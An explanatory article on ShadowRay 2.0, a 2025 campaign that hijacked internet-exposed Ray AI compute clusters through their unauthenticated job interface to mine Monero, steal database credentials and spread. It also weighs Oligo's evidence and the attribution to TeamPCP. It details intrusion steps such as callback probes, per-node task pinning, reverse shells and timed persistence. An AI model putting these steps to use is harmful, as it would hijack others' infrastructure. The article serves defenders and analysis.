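# ShadowRay 2.0: Oligo Security's 2025 report on a botnet built from exposed Ray clusters

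## Ray, its open job interface and the first ShadowRay attacks

ShadowRay 2.0 is the security company Oligo's name for a hacking campaign it made public on 18 November 2025. The attackers targeted internet-facing clusters running Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI computing over many machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that the attackers mined cryptocurrency on the hijacked machines, copied database credentials and used each cluster to look for others to infect. They got in through CVE-2023-48022, a weakness that had been public for two years and that attackers had already used in a campaign Oligo reported in March 2024.

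Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Anyscale maintains it. A programmer writes ordinary Python and marks the functions that can run side by side, and Ray distributes them over the available machines, from one laptop to thousands of servers. AI developers need such a tool because the largest models do not fit in a single machine's memory. In October 2025 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts open-source AI software. By then users had downloaded Ray 237 million times, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, 2025) reports that downloads had grown almost tenfold in a year, and lists companies whose uses of Ray featured at that year's developer conference, including xAI, Apple, Netflix, ByteDance and JPMorgan. Running Ray does not put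 these companies at risk unless strangers can reach their clusters.

### How a job reaches the machines

A Ray cluster consists of one head node and any number of worker nodes. Each node is a machine or a container that acts as one. According to Ray's *Key Concepts* page, the head node can run computations like the others but also manages the cluster. It runs an autoscaler, which adds workers when jobs request more capacity than the cluster has and removes idle ones. It also serves the dashboard, a web page where engineers monitor their jobs, logs and hardware, on port 8265. A port is a numbered channel through which a machine accepts connections.

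Suppose a researcher has a script on a laptop that tries forty settings of a model. The researcher sends it to the cluster through the Jobs API, the interface through which programs give Ray code to run. According to Ray's overview of that interface, a submission has two parts: an "entrypoint", which is the command that starts the program, and a description of the files and software packages the program needs. Both go in an ordinary web request to the dashboard's address. According to *Ray Job* in godaai's online textbook, Ray then packs up the working directory, sends a copy to every node and, by default, runs the entrypoint on the head node. The running script, called the driver, breaks the work into tasks, and Ray places those on nodes with free processors. The job keeps running even if the researcher closes the laptop, and the results can be collected later from its log through the same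 interface.

In Ray's default configuration at the time of the first attacks, no step on this route checked who was submitting the job. The entrypoint could be any command the operating system understands, not just a Python script. Ray's developers write on its *Security* page that Ray does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence; an S3 bucket is a store of files on Amazon's cloud). Google Cloud's guidance on hardening Ray likewise says that anyone who can get a request through to the head node can run code.

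An intruder who can submit jobs can use the same features as a researcher. A job runs with the rights of the Ray process, so it can read the files, passwords and access keys that legitimate jobs use. It can also place tasks on every node. If it requests more processors than the cluster has, the autoscaler may start more machines at the owner's expense, up to any limit the owner has set. A job does not automatically get administrator rights on the machine, which depend on how the owner installed Ray. However, Oligo Security found in 2024 that many of the compromised clusters ran as root, the Linux account with full administrator rights.

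### CVE-2023-48022

Bishop Fox (2023), a security-testing firm, discovered the missing check on 22 August 2023, told Anyscale six days later and published an advisory on 27 November. The advisory covers three flaws in Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Anyscale's next release, 2.8.1, addressed two of them but not the third, the absence of any login on Ray's interfaces. That flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

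To prove that they could run code through the Jobs API, Bishop Fox's testers submitted a job that printed the machine's list of user accounts, then retrieved the list from the job's log. They got the same result through Ray Client, an interface on another port that developers use for interactive work. Ray's documentation described an optional mode in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, but even with this mode on, an administrator could not let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting that colleague run code. On Amazon's cloud, an attacker could also do damage well beyond the cluster, because in a typical installation Ray's nodes held credentials with full rights over the owner's virtual machines and file storage.

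Like Bishop Fox, the researcher Bryce Bearchell noticed the gap, and he reported it twice in the same period through huntr, a platform for vulnerability reports. Huntr closed both reports because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. Anyscale publicly defended this view in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), arguing that Ray is meant to run other people's code and that protection belongs outside the cluster. The catalogue therefore marks the flaw as "disputed", meaning that its status as a vulnerability is in question.

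OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The scoring system rates a flaw on a few fixed questions, and this flaw gets the worst possible rating on nearly all of them. The attack works over a network and needs no unusual conditions. The attacker needs no account, and no user has to click on anything. A successful attack can expose secrets, alter data and shut down the system. The score does not measure how likely an outsider is to reach the interface, so it is the same for a cluster on a sealed network as for one open to the whole internet.

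The catalogue entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the ones in Bishop Fox's advisory, but version 2.8.1 had no login either. Ray first added a login, called token authentication, as an option in version 2.52.0. According to Ray's current documentation, it is on by default for local clusters from 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Bishop Fox also initially swapped the identifiers of the missing login and another bug, a "server-side request forgery" that lets an outsider make Ray fetch web addresses. It corrected the mistake on 4 December 2023, but the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), still classifies the missing login as server-side request forgery, apparently because of the swap.

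### From a private network to the internet

Ray's dashboard listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, according to Ray's *Cluster Management CLI* reference. Oligo wrote in 2024 that the dashboard always listens on 0.0.0.0, which stands for every network address the machine has. That is wrong about the default, but it fits some common ways of installing Ray. Ray's instructions for Docker, a widely used system for running software in isolated containers, require the user to choose an address and give 0.0.0.0 as the example. Oligo found the same setting in Ray's deployment guide for Kubernetes, the standard tool for managing large numbers of containers.

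Convenience also encourages users to expose the dashboard. In *Accessing Ray Dashboard from another machine*, a thread on Ray's user forum, someone with a machine on Google's cloud asks how to open the dashboard in a browser on their own computer. The answer is to change the address to 0.0.0.0 and then set up a proxy, a server that passes requests along. A later reply to another user adds that some authentication may be needed. A user who only changes the address may already have a working dashboard, with no error to show that a step is missing.

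A cluster that listens on every address is exposed only if the machine is also reachable from outside and the cloud provider's firewall lets traffic through to port 8265. Opening that port to the whole internet, rather than just the office or laptop that needs it, exposes the Jobs API along with the dashboard because the two share a port. Oligo's researchers spoke to some industry experts who didn't know that the dashboard included a way to run code. Ray's dashboard guide describes a safer method, an encrypted tunnel from the user's computer to the head node, which leaves port 8265 closed to everybody else.

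### The first campaign, September 2023 to March 2024

Oligo made the first attacks public on 26 March 2024, according to R Street's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, and called the flaw ShadowRay. Anyone who can open Ray's dashboard can read its history of past jobs, including the attackers'. On exposed clusters, Oligo's researchers found jobs that had installed mining software and jobs that had opened reverse shells, which are connections from a hijacked machine to the attacker that let the attacker type commands on it. One disguised script, once decoded, turned out only to look up an internet address belonging to a free testing service, so that the attacker could tell which machine had run it.

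Oligo's start date for the attacks rests on two pieces of evidence, one stronger than the other. The oldest reverse shell that Oligo saw on a Ray cluster ran on 5 September 2023. The first miner it noticed dates from 21 February 2024, and Oligo linked that case to September because the IP address involved had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September. An open port shows that a machine was reachable, not that anyone broke in. If the reverse shell is correctly dated, someone was exploiting Ray's lack of a login nearly twelve weeks before Bishop Fox published. They would not have needed leaked information, because Ray normally accepted jobs without a login. Oligo's statement that attackers had at least seven months slightly overstates the time between 5 September and the publication of its report, which was a little under seven months.

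Oligo's evidence is clearer about what the attackers could have taken than about what they took. The job histories showed that they had read the file that holds a machine's scrambled passwords several times. Oligo also listed secrets they could reach, including production database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack accounts. Some clusters were serving AI models to users at the time, so an intruder could in principle have altered the answers. Oligo mostly described what attackers "could" do with this access. The mining is better documented. The researchers found several mining programs, and because such a program has to send an identifier to the pool that pays it, they could look up one attacker on a pool's public leaderboard, ranked 148th out of 3,216.

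Oligo reported "thousands" of compromised servers and "hundreds" of compromised clusters, which can both be true because a cluster contains many machines. In its summary, Oligo also described thousands of companies and servers as *exposed* to the attack, which is a looser claim. It valued the machines and computing power that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars. Alongside this figure, it gave the price of renting a top GPU machine from Amazon, up to $858,480 a year. At that rate, renting about 1,165 machines for a year would cost a billion dollars. The figure is best read as a list price for computing capacity, not as a measure of the victims' losses or the attackers' income.

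There is little independent confirmation of the attacks. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), the campaign's entry in a standard reference on attackers' methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets, but it cites Oligo's post for every technique. Anyscale's account is more useful because the company had little to gain from the story. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale wrote that Oligo had contacted it claiming to have evidence of attacks on misconfigured clusters, and it released a tool that lets owners check for open ports. It did not dispute the attacks, but said that the clusters it hosts were unaffected because they have authentication switched on.

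### What Oligo sells, and why it returned to Ray

Oligo has a commercial interest in this kind of finding. It is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *Oligo Raises $60 Million for Runtime Security*, and its product monitors software while it runs. SiliconANGLE's *Oligo Security raises $60M as AI speeds up exploit development* (2026) describes a sensor that runs beside a customer's applications and records which code they call, so the customer can ignore flaws in code that never runs. Since April 2026, Oligo has also sold a feature that blocks attacks in progress. Investors had put $140 million into the company by August 2026.

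ShadowRay is close to an ideal advertisement for Oligo's product, which detects attacks on running systems. Many scanners skip the flaw because Ray's maker disputes it, and it shows only when somebody abuses a running system. In its 2024 post, Oligo argues that scanning code before release cannot catch ShadowRay, and offers readers a private briefing. Its 2025 report closes with pictures of the product detecting the attack and an invitation to book a demonstration. Oligo's commercial interest doesn't make the job histories or the mining records less real, and Oligo published technical traces that other defenders can look for on their own machines. That interest is more of a reason for caution about Oligo's adjectives and estimates, such as the billion dollars.

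The second investigation also began with Oligo's customers. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who had both worked on the 2024 post, write that Oligo was examining some customers' systems in 2025 when it noticed that they ran Ray. Oligo was already protecting those installations, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the new campaign affected no customers. But seeing Ray in production prompted the team to check the open internet for the old flaw again, and in early November it found clusters where attackers, who it believed were new, were already running jobs.

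## How the attackers took over clusters and what they used them for

As in 2024, Oligo's researchers reconstructed the attacks mainly from the job histories on open dashboards. This time they also had many of the attackers' scripts from public code repositories, so Lumelsky and Elbaz could compare the attackers' instructions with what happened on real clusters. Press coverage such as CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* repeats their findings without independently confirming them.

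### Finding and entering open clusters

A machine that answers on port 8265 may still refuse a stranger's job, for example because its owner has put a login in front of it. To find clusters that would accept one, the attackers sent large numbers of addresses a tiny job that only contacted interact.sh, a free testing service. Oligo had seen the same trick in the first campaign. Clusters that ran the job showed up in the attackers' records as targets for a real attack. Lumelsky and Elbaz add that this method helps attackers evade tools that look for ordinary scanning, although the test job does leave an entry in the victim's job history.

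The attackers then sent further jobs through the same interface, again without logging in. The simplest checked which operating system the machine ran and which account the job was using. Others unpacked themselves in stages and used only one processor while counting the cluster's processors and GPUs. Some checked whether the machine belonged to Amazon's cloud or had at least four processors, a minimum that the attackers later raised to eight. One script labeled a machine with eight processors and root access a "VERY GOOD BOY". None of this took much skill. Lumelsky and Elbaz searched the web for the entry code and traced it to demonstrations of the flaw that other people had already published.

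When a job failed, the attackers could see why in its log on the open dashboard. Lumelsky and Elbaz found jobs that had failed for lack of permission, followed by altered versions that worked. In one case, the attackers tried to add their own SSH key, which would let them log in to a Linux machine remotely without a password. They tried several users' home directories before they added the key to root's list of approved keys. Oligo infers that the attackers were reading the error logs and correcting their code. That is plausible, though in the SSH key case, a script that tried every account in turn would have produced much the same evidence. Uri Katz, Oligo's director of research, later said in CyberScoop's *Open-source software's archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought* that the payloads changed faster than Oligo was used to seeing, and he attributed the speed to AI.

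### From one node to the whole cluster

Ray normally chooses which nodes run a job's tasks, but a programmer can tie a task to a particular node. The attackers' payload asked Ray for a list of all live nodes and tied one task to each. Every task downloaded and ran the same script, so a single job infected the whole cluster.

The attackers needed no second flaw or stolen password for this step, because worker nodes are built to run whatever Ray assigns to them. The Hacker News (2025) pointed out that the malware also reached nodes that did not face the internet, so blocking outside access to the workers while leaving the head node open would have given little protection. Lumelsky and Elbaz published the code for this step.

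Another security company, Elastic Security Labs, has since investigated an intrusion that began in a similar way, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026). In late October 2026, intruders got in through an exposed Ray job agent, the part of Ray that accepts jobs on a node. They submitted jobs that listed the machine's GPUs, then one that opened a reverse shell, and then added an SSH key. The report does not connect them to ShadowRay 2.0, but it shows that the method still worked almost a year after Oligo's warning.

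### Keeping control

Ray jobs suit scripts prepared in advance, so the attackers opened reverse shells for live control. A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop a reverse shell, because the victim's machine starts the connection. Oligo traced reverse shells to servers in seven countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, and found one shell that had been open for 22 hours.

Others lasted far longer. *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) lists two reverse-shell programs that ran as root on compromised Ray clusters. They started on 21 and 26 September 2025 and were still running on 2 November, 42 and 37 days later. The attackers could have used the machines throughout that time, but the dates don't show how often they did.

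A reverse shell dies when the machine restarts, so the attackers planted several things that would bring their software back:

- a scheduled task that downloaded and ran the latest version of a monitoring script every 15 minutes
- background services, with names suggesting health checks or DNS filtering, that the operating system starts by itself
- extra lines in users' login settings, which run whenever the user opens a command line

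An owner who stopped the miner could see it return within 15 minutes. Closing port 8265 would not have prevented this, because the machine was already fetching instructions itself, at first from GitLab.

### Spread from one cluster to another

In the report's six-step account, a hijacked cluster searches for other Ray dashboards and sends them the test job. If a new cluster runs it, the attacker sees the callback and sends the full payload. The new victim then joins the botnet and starts searching too. Oligo's headline calls the botnet "self-propagating", but in this account the attacker takes part in each new infection.

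A worm in the full sense would carry out the whole cycle itself. Here the callback goes to a service that the attackers monitor, so the searching cluster receives no result, and the attackers deliver the payload. A program on their server may have sent it within seconds of each callback. In that case the spread needed no human effort, but it would have stopped if someone had shut down that server. Or a person may have chosen the victims from a list. It is unclear from Oligo's account which happened. Another sentence in the report describes compromised clusters spraying "attack payloads" at other dashboards, which could mean more than test jobs, but the six steps are more specific. Oligo's phrase in that passage, "worm-like behavior", fits the evidence better than its headline.

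Several other steps were clearly automatic. The scripts that Oligo recovered spread to every node of a cluster, counted its resources, requested a share of them, killed competing miners and reinstalled themselves on a timer without further commands. Oligo describes the spread between clusters but provides no code for it. It also writes that the method creates "exponential growth", but gives no count of infected clusters over time to support this. Oligo believes the campaign as a whole was automated, largely because the attackers quickly replaced an account that GitHub had closed, but that isn't evidence of who sent the payloads.

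Later malware came closer to a true worm. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) analyses a scanner used by TeamPCP, the group that Oligo eventually blamed for ShadowRay 2.0. The scanner automatically searched large blocks of internet addresses for open Docker and Ray systems, checked whether each one could be exploited, and infected those that could. On Docker machines, the infection installed more scanners, which allowed the malware to keep spreading. On Ray clusters, the job that Morag decoded installed a miner.

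### Mining and hiding it

The attackers mainly used the clusters for cryptojacking. They installed XMRig, a widely used open-source program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, and connected it to a mining pool, where many miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds. They encrypted the connection and used the same port as secure websites, so it blended in with ordinary web traffic. In the list of running programs, the miner appeared as a routine part of Linux, a DNS filter or a copy of Python.

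One payload also counted the cluster's processors and submitted a job that requested 60% of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz read this as a way to earn as much as possible without slowing the owner's work enough to attract attention. Yet they also report several compromised clusters with processors 99% busy. This can happen despite the 60% request, because Ray's scheduler reserves the requested processors but does not stop a program from using more. Different attackers may also have been using the same machines.

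The evidence for hidden GPU mining is weaker. Oligo found a cluster of A100s, expensive Nvidia GPUs built for AI work, where programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a hidden miner was running in a separate process that the Ray job had started. But a GPU that holds an idle AI model gives the same two readings, and the report doesn't explain how the dashboard would have missed a GPU in use. The evidence is firmer in Elastic's 2026 case, where, according to The Hacker News, the intruders replaced an Nvidia software library so that monitoring tools displayed 0% use, along with fake temperatures between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius and power readings between 100 and 200 watts.

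There is much better evidence that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers wanted GPUs. After they moved from GitLab to GitHub in November 2025, their payload checked whether a machine had an Nvidia GPU and, if so, used a miner designed for one. They also started using a custom loader that called the operating system directly, bypassing the standard library that many security products watch. Of 65 antivirus products on the scanning site VirusTotal, 28 recognised the miner. In a new mining pool, the attackers rose to first place among just over a hundred registered miners.

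### Rival gangs and a denial-of-service tool

Exposed clusters attract more than one attacker, so the attackers tried to shut out their rivals. Their scripts searched for well-known mining programs by name and killed all except the attackers' own miner, which they identified by its mining pool. The attackers also blocked the addresses of competing pools so that rival miners could not report their work, and changed firewall settings to keep other intruders from getting back in.

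Cryptojackers often include such code as a precaution, so its presence alone doesn't prove that a rival was there. But Oligo also reported seeing several criminal groups fighting over the same processors. If so, not everything found on a compromised cluster belongs to one group. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the reverse shells, for example, could be the work of competing attackers or one group's backup connections.

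Oligo says that the gangs also often terminated the owners' legitimate workloads. One rule killed any process using more than 25% of a processor unless it was the attackers' miner, and a working AI cluster runs many such processes. Killing a company's training run is likely to be noticed, which suggests that the attackers were less consistently careful about staying hidden than the 60% request implies.

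On at least one cluster, the attackers also ran sockstress, a denial-of-service tool that opens connections to a server and keeps them occupied until the server has no resources left for real visitors. Oligo writes that the targets were production websites, but it also suggests that the target was a rival mining pool. The command it published was aimed at port 3333, which mining pools commonly use and ordinary websites do not. The attackers' scripts also blocked traffic to port 3333 to cut off other miners, which supports the rival-pool explanation.

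Oligo also says the attackers may have rented out their botnet for such attacks, but it names no customer and doesn't say whether the target went down. The tool shows that hijacked clusters could be used for more than mining and that somebody tried it, but not that the attackers had a second line of business.

### What the attackers took and what they could have taken

Lumelsky and Elbaz report one clear theft of data. The attackers copied the login details for a MySQL database from the settings of Ray jobs. Those details gave full administrative rights over the database, which a live application was using. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say whether the attackers went on to open the database, change it or sell the access.

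The attackers also searched for Amazon cloud credentials. Oligo found many cloud credentials and security tokens on compromised machines, and some machines had access to Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, but the report doesn't say that the attackers copied the credentials or tokens. Some clusters also held AI models, source code and user data. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers "could steal" these, which an intruder with root access could do, but they don't say that the attackers did.

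Oligo found a network drive attached to one server, with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. It describes the archive as everything the affected company had been doing for the past few years. It presents no evidence that anyone downloaded the archive, such as a record of a large outgoing transfer. Its remark that the contents would expand to "petabytes" is hard to believe, because even one petabyte would require more than four-thousandfold compression, far beyond what is normally possible with code or model files.

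Later accounts dropped these distinctions. Wiz, a cloud-security company, lists cloud tokens, source code, proprietary models and datasets among the data the attackers exfiltrated (copied out). Oligo's report supports a claim of exfiltration only for the database credentials. A victim would still have to treat everything the attackers could reach as possibly stolen, because a lack of evidence that data was copied doesn't prove that it wasn't.

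### What one hijacked cluster was worth

Oligo's largest example is a cluster of more than a thousand nodes. Oligo gives the yearly cost of renting the machines as more than $3 million in one passage and $4 million in another. When the researchers looked, 60% of the cluster was running at full processor load. If every node cost the same and the whole load came from the attackers, they were using computing worth between $1.8 million and $2.4 million a year.

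That is a yearly rate, and Oligo doesn't say how long the attackers held the cluster. One month at that rate would be $150,000 to $200,000. The owner's actual loss could be smaller, because large customers often pay less than the list price, some of the machines might otherwise have been idle, and part of the load may have been the owner's own work. It could be larger if the attack ruined training runs or made the autoscaler rent extra machines.

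Spread over a thousand nodes, this cluster's price of $3 million to $4 million a year comes to between 34 and 46 cents per node per hour. Oligo puts the rent of a single A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the cluster must have consisted of ordinary machines without such chips. Its price therefore doesn't measure what the attackers gained from the GPU clusters they were looking for.

Like Oligo's billion-dollar estimate from 2024, these figures do not measure the attackers' income. A cloud customer pays for processors, memory, storage, networking and the provider's profit, while a miner earns only from the calculations its processors complete. Those earnings depend on the coin's price and on how much computing power everyone else is using to mine it. Renting cloud machines to mine normally costs more than it earns, because if it were profitable, people would do it until the profit was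 gone. The attackers pay no rent, so mining can be profitable for them even if they earn only a small fraction of what the victim pays.

Oligo saw regular payouts from the mining pool but published no total. Little is known about later earnings, but Morag found 15 machines or groups of machines mining Monero in TeamPCP's later campaign and judged that they did not seem to be making much money.

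## Payloads on GitLab and GitHub, and who ran the accounts

The attackers kept their scripts on GitLab and later on GitHub, two websites where programmers store and collaborate on code. This let them update the whole botnet by editing a file. It also left records of their changes and logins, which Oligo later used to try to identify them.

### Hosting malware among ordinary code

Software companies routinely download code from GitLab and GitHub, so their firewalls usually allow it, and one more download attracts little attention. Traffic to an unknown rented server is easier to notice and block. Lumelsky and Elbaz note that malware on GitHub benefits from the trust people place in GitHub's domain and encrypted connection. Accounts are also free, and the platform pays for the storage and bandwidth.

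The attackers often downloaded their mining programs from GitHub's "releases", where projects publish finished software. Some of the repositories (project folders) Oligo inspected had no source code, only releases containing miners, and one seemed to have been online for more than six years. Lumelsky and Elbaz say such repositories are easy to identify. But removing them would not have stopped the attackers from getting miners, because the attackers also downloaded XMRig from its developers' own GitHub page. XMRig is legal software, so GitHub had no obvious reason to remove it.

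Both platforms also keep a history of every change. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers could use this history to compare versions of their malware and undo failed updates, but the changes they describe are more routine. Between 2 and 4 November 2025, the attackers altered the pattern their scripts used to recognise their own miner, and in one update they deleted all the comments from the code. Oligo could follow these edits line by line because the repository was public.

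Infected machines fetched their monitoring script from GitLab every 15 minutes, so the attackers could change what a machine did without connecting to it. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that improvements reached the entire botnet "within hours", although a machine with a working timer would have had them in 15 minutes. Deleting the script stopped the updates, which gave GitLab some power over the botnet, but it did not clean the machines. Miners and reverse shells that were already running could keep running without GitLab, and the attackers had their own file servers.

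The payload used a public lookup service to find which country a machine was in. If it was in China, the payload downloaded a different script that reached GitHub through a proxy. Lumelsky and Elbaz suggest that the proxy was meant to get around Chinese censorship or company rules that block GitHub. Censorship is the better explanation, since the payload chose the script by country. The feature mainly shows that the attackers expected to have victims in China. Lumelsky and Elbaz also see it as a sign of a mature operation, but it takes only a few lines of code.

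### The takedowns

GitLab removed the attackers' account and repository on 5 November 2025, after Oligo reported them. The attackers had lost an account before. A comment in one payload named an older GitLab user that was already blocked.

A new repository went live on GitHub on 10 November. Oligo learned of it from a payload on a compromised Ray cluster and reported it, and GitHub took it down on 17 November. Within two hours the attackers had opened another account. CyberScoop asked about the campaign the next day, and a GitHub spokesperson said the company had "removed the accounts that violate GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies". The spokesperson didn't name the accounts, so it is unclear whether they included the replacement.

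Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the campaign was automated, partly because it recovered in two hours. But that is enough time for one person to register an account, upload a saved copy of the files and change the address in the scripts. The attackers had lost a repository 12 days earlier, so they had reason to keep a copy ready. Their move from GitLab to GitHub had taken five days, which is slow for a system that replaces lost accounts automatically, though changing platforms may have required extra work.

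Redirecting the infected machines would have been harder than opening an account, because their timers still pointed to the deleted repository. The attackers could have sent new jobs through the open Ray ports or used their reverse shells. Redirecting many clusters within hours would be much better evidence of automation, but Oligo doesn't say how or how quickly the attackers did it.

### Did a language model write the payloads?

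Oligo promoted its findings as a case of attackers using "AI to attack AI", because Ray clusters run AI workloads and Oligo believed a large language model wrote some of the payloads.

The evidence is the style of the code. Oligo decoded one payload and found docstrings (short descriptions of what a piece of code does) and commands that printed pointless messages. People have little reason to document code they are about to disguise, while language models often add documentation unasked. One comment, "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", sounds like the answer to a follow-up request. Lumelsky and Elbaz also mention the code's structure and error handling. The later GitHub version had a long list of changes with words in capitals, which they take as a hint that the attackers were feeding results back to an AI tool.

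These clues make it likely that a model helped, but they can't prove it. Human programmers write docstrings too, and the attackers had copied their entry code from published demonstrations, which tend to be well explained. Oligo has no saved prompt or chat, and it doesn't report testing its judgement on code whose authors are known. The style also doesn't show whether a model wrote a whole payload or tidied up an old one. Lumelsky and Elbaz are inconsistent about how sure they are. They say that the docstrings "strongly" imply a model and that the GitLab payloads are "likely" AI-generated, but the report's introduction presents AI authorship as something the analysis shows. They also say the attackers probably used a model to delete the comments, though a simple text-editing command can do that.

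Working attack code was already public and attackers had been exploiting the flaw since 2023, so the attack did not depend on AI, though AI may have made the attackers faster. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that a large gap used to separate reading about a technique from running a campaign with it. Attackers had to understand the research, adapt the code, fix it when it failed and repeat this on many targets. Eriksen thinks language models have "compressed that gap significantly", producing attackers who can do serious damage but are noisy and leave evidence everywhere. He was talking about TeamPCP and similar groups rather than the Ray payloads, but well-commented malware in a public repository fits his description.

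### From IronErn440 to TeamPCP

In November 2025, Oligo knew the attackers only by an account name, IronErn440, and described them as entirely new. On 5 August 2026, it attributed the attacks to TeamPCP. By then TeamPCP was notorious for supply-chain attacks, in which criminals tamper with software that others install. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a notice to companies issued on 2 July, the group planted malicious code in developers' tools including Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. The altered updates looked normal but stole passwords and access keys, and the group also extorted victims.

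Jobs on compromised clusters downloaded scripts from IronErn440's GitLab repository, but anyone could have used a public repository. Login records that GitLab gave Oligo are better evidence that the account's owner sent the jobs. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that a server in Indonesia received reverse shells from one victim between 15 October and 2 November 2025, when all of that victim's shells ended at once. Between 2 and 4 November, IronErn440 logged in to GitLab from that server's address. The older blocked account, least3654, had also used the address. On 16 November it was receiving reverse shells again, from a second victim.

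This is strong evidence that whoever ran the accounts also controlled hijacked clusters. It would be quite a coincidence for a stranger's server to receive shells from Ray clusters just before and after the owner of the Ray malware used it to log in, though two customers could in theory have shared the server or rented it one after the other. Lumelsky and Elbaz overstate this slightly when they write that the address served both purposes "simultaneously", since the published dates overlap only on 2 November.

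The GitLab logins are the most direct evidence in Oligo's case, as Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* says, but they don't involve TeamPCP. Nothing about the Indonesian address identifies the group.

Oligo links the compromised Ray clusters to TeamPCP through a web domain and a control server. On 26 July 2025, a compromised cluster logged a command to download a script from the domain. In late 2025, TeamPCP's GitHub account listed that domain as its official website. The listing alone doesn't show that TeamPCP controlled the domain, but by April 2026 an address under it was also sending visitors to TeamPCP's Telegram channel, which would have been hard to arrange without control of the domain.

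The control server supplied the two long-running reverse-shell programs that Oligo found on Ray clusters, and received their connections. In February 2026 TeamPCP's domain pointed to this server. Oligo had listed the server's address in its November 2025 report, before the name TeamPCP became public, so it cannot have picked the address to fit the group. An FBI notice also lists the address among the technical traces of TeamPCP. The FBI credits its list to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, so Oligo was not alone in connecting the server with the group, though the FBI did not discover the link separately. The notice doesn't mention Ray, and CVE-2023-48022 is not among the four flaws it lists.

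The domain and the server are therefore good evidence that someone using TeamPCP's equipment broke into Ray clusters in 2025. They don't show that this person also ran IronErn440. Oligo had found several gangs fighting over the same clusters, so IronErn440's scripts and TeamPCP's reverse shells could have come from rivals. Oligo doesn't say whether the programs connected to TeamPCP's server were running on either of the two victims in the GitLab timeline. Even if they were, that would only show that both sets of malware were on the same machine.

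Oligo says that the accounts and TeamPCP share infrastructure and "common operational artifacts", but the specific evidence it gives connects each of them to hijacked Ray clusters rather than to each other. The published timeline doesn't include a login to IronErn440's account from TeamPCP's server, or a script in IronErn440's repository that contacted the server. Either would settle much of the question of who ran the accounts.

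Criminals also share and rent servers. KrebsOnSecurity reported that an alias of TeamPCP's alleged leader was linked to a server-hosting business advertised on crime forums, including in a September 2025 post. There is no evidence that the control server belonged to that business, but the link is a reason not to assume that everyone who used a TeamPCP server was a member of the group.

Oligo also traces TeamPCP back to a series of attacks on internet-facing servers between 2020 and August 2025, which defenders named TA-NATALSTATUS. The script on the July 2025 Ray cluster had the same file name as one from those attacks and was in a folder with the same unusual name. Oligo found three more matching script names in TeamPCP's malware. The security company CloudSEK had earlier identified an address under TeamPCP's domain as TA-NATALSTATUS's backup server.

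The backup server is better evidence than the script names, but the earliest security certificates for the domain date from 11 May 2025, so it can't connect TeamPCP to anything before then. For earlier activity, going back to 2020, Oligo relies mostly on reused scripts and folder names, which criminals can copy from any machine they infect. In Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, Eriksen explains that TeamPCP itself cloned Shai-Hulud, a worm that unknown attackers had released in 2025, and that news reports then regularly blamed TeamPCP for the original.

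TeamPCP claimed to have "rebranded" in late 2025, which supports the idea that it has an earlier history but doesn't identify that history. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity that the group is "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator" but a community of skilled individuals around one central figure. One member could therefore have brought old scripts, or an old botnet, from somewhere else.

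Oligo says at the start of its post that it has evidence that TeamPCP was responsible for ShadowRay 2.0, but its conclusion is more cautious. There it says that the continuity could reflect a rebrand, shared operators or close collaboration between related groups, and that nobody can tell which with complete certainty. If groups collaborated, attributing the campaign to TeamPCP alone would be too simple. Lumelsky and Elbaz thank GitLab and Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, for independently reviewing the work, but quote neither endorsing the conclusion.

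### The arrests in Australia

Three weeks after Oligo's post, police in Western Australia arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, men aged 21 and 23. *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from the European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, reports that the Australian Federal Police announced the arrests on 27 August. The police estimated that the group had compromised more than 1,000 organisations and taken at least 300 gigabytes of data.

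The authorities have presented a case about tampered software. A transcript of the press conference, ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), shows that the Australian and American investigations began in April 2026, after security companies reported malicious code in open-source software. The FBI's representative spoke of the attack TeamPCP launched in March 2026. None of the speakers mentioned Ray, ShadowRay or cryptocurrency mining, although the police alleged money laundering through cryptocurrency.

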